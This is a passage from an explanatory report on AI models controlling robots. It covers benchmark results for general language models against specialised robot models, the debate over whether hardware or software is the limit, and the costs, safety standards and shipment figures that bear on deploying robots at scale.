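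Giving a language model the same demonstrations as its rivals is fair. The extra steps are harder to justify in a test of practical skill, because a simulator stays paused while the model thinks and is not damaged when the model fails. But the gains show that many of Astra's failures under the standard rules happened because it ran out of steps, not because the tasks were beyond its ability.

Demonstrations helped less when the task changed. Astra scored lowest on a group of RoboDojo tasks that had no demonstrations, where it used notes from the other groups. It also failed in ways that more time couldn't fix. After knocking over a cup, it stood the cup up and continued pouring, although the liquid had already spilled onto the table. In another task, it concluded that a mug was hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, but the peg had not gone through the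 handle.

### Results on real robots

In tests on real robots, Cai and colleagues gave Astra no demonstrations and usually limited it to an hour. It controlled eight kinds of robot, from single arms to a humanoid, without special training for any of them. People wrote notes for it on things like joint limits and camera positions, and sometimes on where to grip an object.

The model's success depended much more on the task than on the robot. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts, folded cloth in 2 of 4 attempts on one arm, succeeded in 9 of 23 searches with a wheeled robot, and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. The samples are small, but the difference between 17 of 18 and 0 of 11 is too large to be chance.

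Without help, Astra failed all three attempts to grasp a toy using one robot with human-like hands. After a person wrote out how the fingers should close, it succeeded all three times. So some of Astra's apparent generality comes from an expert who prepares the robot. A company that wanted to use Astra for hundreds of different jobs would have to pay for that preparation or find a way to automate it.

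Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 worth of tokens. Those figures seem to include failed attempts, since Playground expects both to fall about ninefold if the model finishes nine in ten. If so, a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50.

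### Speed and unexpected events

The main practical objection to using general models directly is currently that they are slow. On RoboDojo, the standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, while GPT-6 Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. With ten times as many steps, an attempt took over three hours. On the real humanoid, Astra spent about 90 percent of the time computing, and one attempt at moving an object lasted more than an hour.

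Cai and colleagues built a simulated flat where time keeps passing while the model thinks. Astra watched an egg cook and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. Deciding took eight seconds, but the burner wasn't off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg had charred. In another run, Astra opened the refrigerator to put milk away, switched to carrying fruit, and left the door open for almost eight minutes. It also kept pushing an unfamiliar tap that it should have turned, until the sink overflowed. The researchers chose these episodes to illustrate failures, so we can't tell from them how common such failures are.

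A faster model would have saved the egg but wouldn't necessarily have closed the refrigerator, because Astra had lost track of a change it had made itself. Memory and feedback matter in simpler tasks as well. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that Astra's success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 percent, and its average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes, when testers stopped the system connecting it to a simulated robot from reporting how far each movement had missed its target. Without a record of its earlier actions, Astra put a block into a box in only two of four layouts, compared with all four when it had the record. In both failures it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it.

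Costs vary widely with the task. Toropov paid about $5 per attempt to select an object. That price may be acceptable for an unusual job that would otherwise need a new program, but not for one a worker repeats every minute.

### What "doubling every five weeks" means

Playground offers evaluations of robot models and publishes a ranking, the Robot Intelligence Index. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single rating, much like a chess rating. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of outscoring the other model on the same benchmark. In general:

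odds = 10^(difference in rating ÷ 400)

In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 2,051, compared with about 1,250 for π0, the best model in October 2024. The difference of roughly 800 points puts Astra's odds of beating π0 at about 100 to 1, with every extra 120 points doubling the odds. Over two years the leading model's odds against π0 doubled about every five months, and since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks.

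The index measures how often one model outscores another, not by how much. If one model always completed 12 percent of tasks and another always completed 10 percent, the first would win every comparison, though neither would be useful. So a doubling in the odds doesn't mean that a robot can do twice as many jobs, work twice as fast or succeed twice as often.

The five-week figure also comes from a very short period. Four successive leaders had stayed near 20 to 1 until Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 points within eight days in November, which multiplied the odds by five. Fitting a smooth curve to these points makes that jump look like a steady rate.

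Five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025 give better reason to believe that progress has sped up. The share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then from 25 to 43 percent in three months. This measure counts completed tasks, so a model can't raise it just by narrowly beating an older one.

If the pace since September lasts another year, Playground predicts that the best model will finish about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, in about 3 minutes and for $12 each. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter. The forecast also assumes that ratings translate into success in a particular way. If the odds of outscoring π0 doubled every five weeks, they would grow more than 1,000-fold in a year, while going from one success in ten to nine in ten multiplies the odds of success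 by 81. Nobody has enough data yet to know how stable the relationship between ratings and success is.

### General intelligence or training for robots

Some researchers see these results as a sign that physical skill follows from general intelligence, in which case every improvement in general AI should also improve robot control. Others attribute them to AI companies starting to train their models for robots. If they are right, the improvement depends on what companies choose to train, and a model could become much better at mathematics without getting better at controlling robots.

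General ability matters when language models control robots. Across 21 models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding ability and robot control. Astra can also work out useful behaviour that demonstrations rarely contain. When it was putting a flower into a vase with a two-armed robot, the camera on the arm holding the flower didn't show the vase's opening. Astra moved the free arm until that arm's camera showed the opening, then inserted the flower. Cai and colleagues point out that people operating a robot watch from their own position, so they rarely move its cameras for a better view. A model that only imitated them would have little chance to learn to move the cameras this way.

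The newest leaders are much better at robot control than their coding scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above the trend for models released before October, a ninefold advantage in the odds by the index's formula, and Fable 5.2 is 190 points above it. Both gaps hardly change after also adjusting for a broad measure of general intelligence. Robot ratings also haven't risen in proportion to coding scores. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose by 20 and the robot rating by only 70 points. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose by only 7, but the robot rating rose by 317 points.

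Playground believes that companies are fine-tuning their models for robot use, though it accepts that public results can't establish the cause. Another possible cause is training in spatial reasoning for other purposes. OpenAI's launch demonstrations for GPT-6 Astra included 3D models of a house and a car transmission. The ability to make such 3D models would help a language model place a gripper but barely affect its score on a coding test. There is also evidence of wider commercial interest in robots. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* lists a Financial Times report that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot are developing "brains" for humanoid robots.

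The evidence best fits a combination of general ability and training specifically for robot control. General ability explains most of the differences among older models, but not the jump in November. If companies did train specifically for robot control, they achieved a lot in a few months, which would support the view that capable controllers will come soon after AGI. It would also mean that high scores on familiar benchmarks may overstate how well a model performs on new tasks. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the simulated humanoid but finished only one job in Robots' Last Exam, even with floating grippers.

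### Where specialised models still lead

In October, RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark with 78 tasks, compared general models with models built for robots. Opus 5.5 scored 76.28 percent overall and GPT-6 Astra 75.99. According to 新智元, the four language models in the test did far better than specialised ones at following instructions and at spatial understanding. All four scored lower than the specialised model Paimon at general manipulation, which included opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

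Contact with objects caused many of the failures. Astra could approach a bowl with a robot hand but not pick it up, even after the testers described the shape of the fingers and palm. It could lift a phone or a network cable but not line it up with the socket. Some mistakes were easier to correct. A model that recognised a pot but held it awkwardly could lift it properly with both hands once the testers told it to use the handles.

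Physical Intelligence's robots, by contrast, have inserted keys and completed most of Holson's challenges. Those results aren't directly comparable with RoboColiseum's, because the company had trained its robots on the task and could choose when to show a success. But the results do show that learning from demonstrations can produce movements that are still difficult for general models.

It is less clear which specialised model is best. RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of robot models, marks models with few trials on its leaderboard. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that one of the contenders for first place, from the Chinese startup Spirit, had too few trials for much confidence. On Playground's index, specialised models have kept improving at roughly the older, slower rate.

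They are also smaller, which is a practical advantage. Multiverse Computing shrank π0.5 by 60 percent so that it could run on a small onboard computer with 8 GB of memory, on which the original had run out of memory. One of the two smaller versions scored 30.8 percent on the MolmoSpaces benchmark, compared with 20.5 percent for the original. That is still a low score, but Astra is far too large to run on a robot.

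Researchers disagree about whether the specialised models will remain in use. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could plausibly handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen at Princeton doubts that Astra will replace the specialised models, because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Robots would also probably need a small local model in case their internet connection failed.

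In the RoboDojo experiments, Astra and π0.5 did far better together than either did alone, which suggests that general and specialised models will work together, at least for now. The specialised model can supply quick movements while the general one detects mistakes and changes the plan. For this to be affordable, the larger general model would have to review only the movements likely to go wrong, and Astra is still unreliable at detecting when something has gone wrong.

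## Whether the robot's body or its control software is the limit

Roboticists disagree about whether a perfect controller would make today's robots useful. Cotra leans towards thinking it would, while Lee expects that poor hands, short battery life and frequent repairs would still hold them back. The answer affects forecasts because a company can take less than a day to send new software to every robot it has sold, but a new hand takes years to design, test and manufacture. The evidence so far suggests that software is the main limit on light work that a robot can do by sight, such as moving goods between bins. The body matters more when a job depends on touch or lasts a whole shift.

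### The case against today's bodies

Rodney Brooks, whose companies have made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several kinds of factory robot, makes the best-known argument that hardware limits robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he points out that the hairless skin of the human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. Brooks says no laboratory has built touch sensing good enough for skilled manual work.

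His second point is that robot makers lack suitable training data. Computers learned to recognise speech from recordings in formats that engineers had already refined for human listeners. Telephone companies, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a person needs to understand it. Nobody has a comparable way to record a touch, send it to someone and play it back. When Brooks was writing, the robot makers Figure and Tesla planned to train humanoids on videos of people using their hands. He thinks such videos leave out too much information, however many a company collects.

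Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed by anaesthetic, she fumbles several matches and takes about four times as long.

A manipulation researcher named Oliver drew the opposite lesson in the comments under the essay. The woman had relied on touch all her life, yet she needed only about 20 more seconds to find a method that worked without it. He expected that with practice she would become about as good as she had been with touch. His own group has built soft robot hands that handle objects for long periods without any sensors, because the material gives way around the object. He still agreed that dexterity will eventually need sensing.

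Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing. Without touch, he said, no one can pull the right object out of a bag they can't see into. But when a reader suggested infrared, ultrasonic and other sensors as substitutes, Brooks said he was only arguing against relying on ordinary cameras, which is a narrower claim than his title suggests. Researchers have started to collect the missing touch data. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built a glove with a robot hand attached. The hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records what its touch sensors detect.

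Holson's 15 household challenges have since tested the narrower claim. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025), Holson listed the weaknesses of robots trained by demonstration: no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and precision of about one to three centimetres. He picked tasks he thought would force companies to fix these problems, but Physical Intelligence did most of the tasks with simple grippers and cameras. Holson told *Scientific American* that a camera close to the fingers lets the robot "see forces" by watching the rubber on the gripper bend or a knife press into bread.

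Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the robots did 10 tasks by a strict count, or 11 including an orange that a robot peeled with a tool the rules didn't allow. The average success rate was 52 percent. The company also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model that had no earlier training on robots, and it never succeeded. Better software therefore made a large difference with the same gripper. But the company blamed the gripper for two failures, because it was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel the orange without a tool.

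Cameras can replace touch more often than Brooks expected, though the robots usually work more slowly as a result. Understanding AI (2026) reports that the robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of these tasks. In January 2026 Holson published a harder set of tasks, which includes hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, no one had announced a solution to any of them.

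### Heat, wear and falls

Lee's argument is as much about endurance as about hands. He contrasts the human body, which can work for decades and heals when cut, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days. He also suggests that engineers may be unable to match the body at all with steel and plastic. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but no one knows how to build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch.

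Heat already limits how long some humanoids can work. Unitree's G1, one of the most common, used to carry a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before it had to cool for 30 to 60 minutes. According to a robotics analyst quoted by Understanding AI, operators now get five to 15 minutes of work for every ten minutes of rest. The share of time the robot can work has therefore risen from at most 14 percent to between 33 and 60 percent. Unitree uses cheap components, so more expensive robots may do better. A better controller could waste less energy, but the motors still heat up when the robot crouches or holds a load.

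Falls are a more serious problem for robots that work near people. Most legged humanoids balance by making fast, powerful corrections with their motors. If a correction fails, the legs are already moving quickly, and cutting the power doesn't remove the energy of that motion. Brooks points out that doubling a robot's size in every direction multiplies its mass by eight, so the same movements carry eight times the energy. The larger robot also has twice as far to fall, so its fall releases 16 times the energy. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size humanoid while it walks.

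Even a perfect controller couldn't prevent every fall, because hardware can fail. Some of Agility Robotics' humanoids collapsed when they crouched because a circuit board in the leg had flexed over time and disconnected a cable. Companies can avoid much of the danger by using wheels, as Brooks's current company does in warehouses, but a wheeled robot can't climb stairs. The danger of falling is therefore a good argument against today's legged humanoids but a weaker one against robots in general.

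### What people can do by remote control

People who think software is the limit argue that if a person can do a job by controlling a robot remotely (teleoperation), the robot's body must be capable of it. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, calls today's hardware "exceptional" in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) and says that people who blame it are "making excuses". Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence make a similar case in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer, because Physical Intelligence sells robot software and Brooks sells robots that compete with humanoids for investment.

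Remotely controlled humanoids have done a fair range of light work. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a party in October 2024, apparently under human control. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset has used 1X's NEO to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. NEO was much less capable on its own. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, praised NEO's skill under remote control but had yet to see any humanoid do a household chore from start to finish.

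The best measurement comes from PhAIL, a benchmark in which a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Its makers had people do the job by hand and through the robot, then let four robot models try. *Introducing PhAIL* (2026) gives these results, from which the time per item follows:

| Who moves the items | Items per hour | Seconds per item | Items completed |
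|---|---|---|---|
| A person, by hand | 1,331 | 2.7 | 100% |
| A person driving the robot | 330 | 10.9 | 100% |
| π0.5, the best of the four models | 64 | 56 | 48.5% |

Working through the robot made people about four times slower, and replacing the person with software made the robot about five times slower again. The fourfold slowdown is probably not all due to the robot's body, because remote operators can't feel what they are touching or judge depth reliably, so they move slowly and overcorrect, according to The Robot Report. A perfect controller wouldn't have those handicaps and could work faster than the remote operator with the same arm. On this task, the body therefore accounts for a slowdown of at most four times and the software for at least five.

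Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, later found a roughly sevenfold gap between the best model and the remote operator, using a method that also penalises the robot for items it loses. The four models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which might finish more of the items but would probably move fewer per hour because it spends so long computing between movements.

Bin picking puts little strain on the hardware, though, because the objects are light and visible and the arm is bolted down with a permanent power supply. Teleoperation can also reveal a body's weaknesses. Researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system in which a humanoid copies its operator's whole posture. The robot's motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes, especially during crouching. The demonstrations people usually cite are short and rarely include digging, power tools or heavy lifting. They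 show that a body can do at least that much once, but provide little evidence about whether it could do the job all day.

### What people can do with less capable hands

People with reduced use of their hands provide another test, because a human brain is controlling something closer to a robot's gripper. People with numb fingertips grip harder and fumble fast movements, but they can still pick up a full glass without spilling it. Some people with permanent numbness learn to guide their hands by eye. Some people who have lost an arm use a split hook to farm, weld and do construction work. The hook is a pair of rigid fingers that the wearer opens by pulling a cable with the shoulder.

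These cases show that a good controller can make up for a crude hand in a surprising range of jobs, but not that it can do so without sensing force. The woman with the matches had lost feeling only in her fingertips and could still sense the rest of her hand and the effort in her muscles. A hook wearer feels some of the grip through the cable and the load through the arm. Many robots get less information than that. People also take months or years to become skilled with a hook, and they can choose work that suits it.

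GPT-6 Astra's trouble grasping a toy with a human-like robot hand was also a control problem. Written instructions for the fingers fixed it, so the hand was already good enough for that task.

### Why walking improved before handling objects

Robots now walk well because both their bodies and their software improved. At a 2015 competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency, humanoids kept falling over. Engineers at the time controlled each movement with a separate hand-written program and simplified equations for the robot's physics. They now mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a controller practises extensively in simulation and learns which responses keep the robot upright.

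Researchers had tried reinforcement learning on legged robots before. Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta Magazine that a robot with conventional motors "just breaks" whenever the controller makes a mistake. In 2016, legged robots began to use quasi-direct-drive actuators, the kind he had developed for his Cheetah robots. These actuators use little gearing, so a joint gives way instead of breaking when something hits it. The electric current in the motor also shows roughly how much force the joint is exerting, so the robot needs fewer force sensors.

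At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, compared with more than 20 seconds for the fastest robot a year earlier. In AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin describes 55 humanoid football teams at this year's RoboCup, and credits the progress to better hardware as well as learned walking controllers. In July, Anthropic found that leading general language models still couldn't control a humanoid without such a controller. Walking also still needs work, and two leading humanoid engineers told Quanta Magazine that their robots couldn't handle every staircase or doorway.

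Handling objects is harder because the objects respond in so many ways. A floor stays where it is, while a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all behave differently when a robot picks them up. Small errors can also produce large forces. A common way to control force is to make the arm behave like a spring:

force = stiffness × distance between the arm's target and its actual position

Suppose a robot aims one centimetre too far into a table. If its arm has a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, it presses with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram object. At 200 newtons per metre, it presses with only 2 newtons. A soft arm is less likely to break an egg but can't push a tight plug into a socket, so the robot has to adjust its stiffness for each direction and stage of a job. An arm drawing on a whiteboard, for example, should be soft towards the board and stiff along it.

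Engineers have known how to control the force a robot applies for more than 40 years, but their methods need detailed knowledge of the task. Learned controllers are more general, but most learn positions rather than forces, because videos and recorded demonstrations contain little information about force. Robots can compensate by moving slowly. Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas moves fluidly when it touches only the floor, but very slowly when it grasps car parts. Scott Kuindersma, who recently left the company, says that some useful tasks don't need force control, but that any useful autonomous humanoid will need more than position control.

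Most of the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed expect the solution to combine hardware and software again. They want touch sensors that produce better training data, and strong, light hands that yield on contact. None of them thinks robots will need artificial muscles. If they are right, a perfect controller would let today's arms do much more but would still lack some of the information it needs.

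### Robot hands in 2026

The standard robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Brooks wrote in 2025 that no one had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. A year later, hand design still involved trade-offs. Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics, whose Atlas robot has a four-fingered hand, says "you're always giving up on something". *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Dave Lee, 2026) quotes him from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. According to the magazine, hands that pack everything into a human shape are fragile, expensive or both, and for now are useful only for research and demonstrations.

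Companies are buying many more dexterous robot hands. Gasgoo, a Chinese trade publication, reported in *Dextrous Hands* (2026) that Shanghai's main AI conference had listed them as a major product category for the first time. People's Daily's *Getting a grip* (2026) gives Chinese sales of about 19,200 hands in 2025 and a forecast of 70,200 for 2026, enough for about 35,000 two-handed robots. In an August competition, the winning pair of hands picked up a screwdriver and fastened 18 screws in under five minutes, or about 17 seconds per screw. That takes dexterity, but a purpose-built machine can fasten screws without fingers.

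Durability figures are easier to find for parts than for whole robot hands. *A Review of Recent Advances in Soft Robotic Dexterous Hands* (Ma, 2025) describes air-powered fabric bellows rated for millions of cycles. A hand that closes every five seconds completes 5,760 cycles in an eight-hour shift, so a million cycles would last about 174 shifts. A person working at that pace for 30 years would close their hand about 40 million times. A rating for the bellows also doesn't cover the valves, joints or skin around them.

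The price of the rest of the body is no longer an obvious obstacle. Unitree lists the G1 at $13,500, and 1X lists NEO at $20,000. Holson describes touch sensing as much worse, more expensive and more delicate than camera technology. But *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* describes a Figure humanoid that used touch sensors and cameras in its palms during a four-minute autonomous task with 61 actions. Figure has therefore moved beyond the video-only approach that Brooks criticised.

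Brooks predicted in 2018 that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and he hoped to see them by 2040. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he keeps that prediction and says that no robot has reliably shown it can help an elderly person with even one task such as getting out of bed or washing. Both the hands and the danger of falls are obstacles to this kind of care, since the robot has to touch and support someone frail.

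### Jobs that are hard on either view

Three kinds of work remain difficult whether the main limit is the robot's body or its software. Of the three, handling flexible cables is the most likely to become easier with better software. Machines already cut, strip and crimp the wires for a vehicle's wiring harness, but people still do most of the assembly, because a loose cable has no fixed shape and harnesses vary so much. Laboratory robots are only starting to route single wires into clamps. A model that could predict how a cable will bend would solve much of the problem, even for a robot with a simple gripper.

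Work done by feel depends more on the robot's body. A mechanic may have to connect a plug behind a panel or find a bolt inside a cabinet, where neither eyes nor a wrist camera can see. A camera in the palm helps only until the object covers it. Holson said no one knows yet how robots might find keys in a pocket.

A free-standing robot has difficulty exerting large forces. People can push about three times as hard when braced against something firm as when standing in the open. Industrial arms can lift more than two tonnes, but they are bolted to the floor. A mobile robot could clamp itself to a wall or a heavy cart if its body were strong enough and its controller could find a safe place to hold on. Employers could also redesign some of the work that requires large forces to make it easier for machines.

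### Which observation would settle it

Cotra wants to see a graph of how quickly robot hands are improving, and to know whether someone could build a great hand for $100 million. If they could, a lack of money or demand would be holding hands back. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easily people can repair them. He concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps with bigger knobs on the machines they use. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids would persuade him that he was wrong, even if their hands stayed mediocre.

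Those trends would show whether robots are becoming useful, but not whether the body or the software is the limit. A larger version of the PhAIL comparison would help to show that. Practised operators with good force feedback would control robots remotely for full shifts, on a broad sample of real jobs that included wiring and repairs behind panels. If they finished nearly all of the work at a speed an employer would pay for, today's bodies would be good enough. If they couldn't, either the body or the remote connection might be at fault. Researchers could then keep the controller the same and change only the hand. For example, GPT-6 Astra failed all 11 of its attempts to insert a plug. If it succeeded with a hand that could sense contact with the socket, the old hand was the limit, whereas success by a later model with the old hand would mean the limit was the software.

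## From working prototypes to millions of reliable robots

After a robot passes a demanding test, its developers still have to get it to do the job thousands of times without help, bring its cost below that of the person it replaces, and manufacture it in large numbers. Driverless taxis show how long it can take to reach that level of reliability, even when the vehicle already exists.

### The work that failures create

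A robot that performs 500 actions a day and succeeds 99 percent of the time fails five times a day. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, give a busier example: at 10,000 movements a day, the same success rate produces 100 mistakes. Someone has to notice each failure and put it right. If that takes 15 minutes, a person working an eight-hour shift can look after this many robots:

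| Success per action | Failures at 500 actions a day | Human time per robot | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 a day | 12.5 hours a day | less than one |
| 99% | 5 a day | 75 minutes a day | 6 |
| 99.9% | one every 2 days | 7.5 minutes a day | 64 |
| 99.99% | one every 20 days | 45 seconds a day | 640 |

A robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time makes more work than one full-time employee can handle. Raising the success rate from 99 to 99.9 percent cuts the human labour tenfold, but a demonstration would rarely reveal the difference, because a robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time has an 82 percent chance of completing 20 attempts without a failure. The buyers Moravec met wanted six months between mistakes, which at this pace of work requires a success rate of about 99.999 percent.

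The 15 minutes it takes to fix each failure matter as much as the success rate. If an operator can fix the problem remotely in 30 seconds instead, one person can look after 30 times as many robots. But some failures, such as dropping a patient, do serious harm regardless of how many robots each person can look after.

### Waymo and Starship

Google's self-driving car project, now the Alphabet company Waymo, gave a passenger a ride on public roads with no driver in 2015. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Lee recalled in his debate with Cotra that Waymo's software already handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years before the debate, but that it proved very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent.

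By September 2026 the public could use Waymo's cars in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). A month later, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reported 15 metropolitan areas and 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles, about a third of the number of yellow taxi licences in New York. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier.

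Waymo did all this by fitting computers and sensors to vehicles from other manufacturers, so it spent the eleven years since that first ride mostly on software, sensors, testing and getting permission to operate. A company that also has to develop a durable robot hand has more to do.

Growth may now be much faster. Waymo aims for 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). That would double the fleet about every six months. But even Waymo's mature service has had setbacks. The company kept its cars off freeways for more than two months this year, and its California rides fell 3 percent between the second and third quarters.

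The cars still rely on people. In the third quarter, Waymo's remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides. The state's figures don't show how many people this took. If each case lasted three minutes, the total would be 88 hours of work a day, or 11 eight-hour shifts, although Waymo would need more staff than that to cover busy periods. Other staff have to clean, charge and repair the cars. The cars also drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a rider, which adds to wear and to requests for help.

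Waymo can run a business with four requests for help per 100 rides because a car that needs help can usually stop and wait for advice. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil has fewer safe places to stop, and a remote adviser can't physically help if it drops something.

Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry food at four miles an hour, are a much simpler product that also spread slowly. Lee saw them working well at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere. He isn't sure why, since the hardware needed no breakthrough. His best guess is that food delivery earned too little to pay for human maintenance and the engineering still needed to make the robots reliable and easy to repair.

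### Safety rules for robots near people

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, allows a robot to share space with people if it slows or stops when someone comes close, or if it can't hit them hard enough to injure them. For the second option, engineers use limits on force and pressure for each part of the body. Either way, the robot often has to work more slowly than it could behind a fence.

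Legged humanoids have an additional problem, because the usual emergency stop cuts the power and makes them fall over. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Employers can avoid the problem by keeping people out of the robot's area, but that rules out most work in shops and hospitals. Another standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots, whose work involves contact with people.

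These rules lengthen the time between a working prototype and widespread use. They also make reliability more valuable, because having someone clean up after an accident doesn't meet a safety standard.

### What an hour of robot work costs

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and the economy, makes one of the most optimistic estimates of robot costs. He assumes a $10,000 robot that works round the clock for three years, which comes to about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance roughly doubles that, and electricity adds three cents. He allows up to $10 an hour at first for running the AI, but expects that cost to become negligible within six years. The total would eventually be under $1 an hour.

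The cost of a robot's work depends heavily on durability, speed and supervision. A $30,000 robot that lasts two years and works 2,000 hours in each costs $7.50 an hour. If an attendant earning $30 an hour looks after six robots, that adds $5. If the robot works at a quarter of a person's speed, the employer needs four of them, so the work a person does in an hour costs $50, before repairs, electricity and computing. Raising the success rate from 99 to 99.9 percent would bring this down to about $32, if one attendant could then look after sixty robots. If the robots also matched a person's speed, at the same price per robot, the cost would fall to about $8.

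Humanoid robot prices have already fallen a long way. Unitree's average humanoid sold for about $85,000 in 2023 and $25,000 in 2025, according to figures from the company's stock market prospectus reported in eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. The research firm IDC valued the nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 at over $740 million, or about $30,000 each, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). NOETIX's Bumi sells for less than $1,600, but NOETIX designed it for companionship and entertainment rather than work, so its price is little guide to the price of a robot that could replace a warehouse worker.

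Many customers rent robots instead of buying them. Renting makes it easier to try a robot and moves some of the risk of breakdowns from the customer to the fleet's owner.

### How many humanoids exist and what they do

About 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024, according to Rachman and colleagues. For 2025, the research firm Omdia estimates over 13,000 (Fortune, 2026), Counterpoint Research estimates 16,000 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, 2026), and IDC estimates over 18,000 (*From Task Execution to Value Creation*, 2026).

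Estimates of shipments differ more widely for the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide, and one of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) quotes the head of a Chinese industry body who put China's shipments above 40,000. The counts probably differ in whether they include small, toy-like or wheeled machines. Counterpoint later estimated worldwide shipments at over 16,000 for the third quarter and over 38,000 for the first nine months, as reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

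Most of these robots don't do work that an employer would otherwise pay a person to do. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts over 60 percent of the first half's shipments in entertainment, research and the production of training data. About 19 percent went into service and guidance, such as greeting visitors, while 13 percent went into manufacturing and 5 percent into logistics. Manufacturing and logistics together received about 4,000 robots, some of which were on trial production lines.

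TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites a very different estimate from Smart Analytics Global, which assigns over 70 percent of shipments to industrial and commercial uses, although "commercial" could include robots that entertain shoppers. IDC's figures are closer to Counterpoint's, with research and education, performances and government data centres taking 69 percent of shipments in the first half, down from 83.8 percent in 2025. The share going to these uses is clearly falling, although its size is uncertain. In the third quarter, shops, theme parks and public places provided most of the growth.

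Ordinary industrial robots are far more common. *The jagged frontier gets a body* (Candelon and Asséo, 2026) reports that China alone installed 354,000 of them in 2025, 59 percent of the world total. Lee thinks a humanoid is the wrong choice for most tasks today, because a simpler, sturdier machine can do 90 percent of the job if a person sets the box of parts next to it.

### Targets and deliveries

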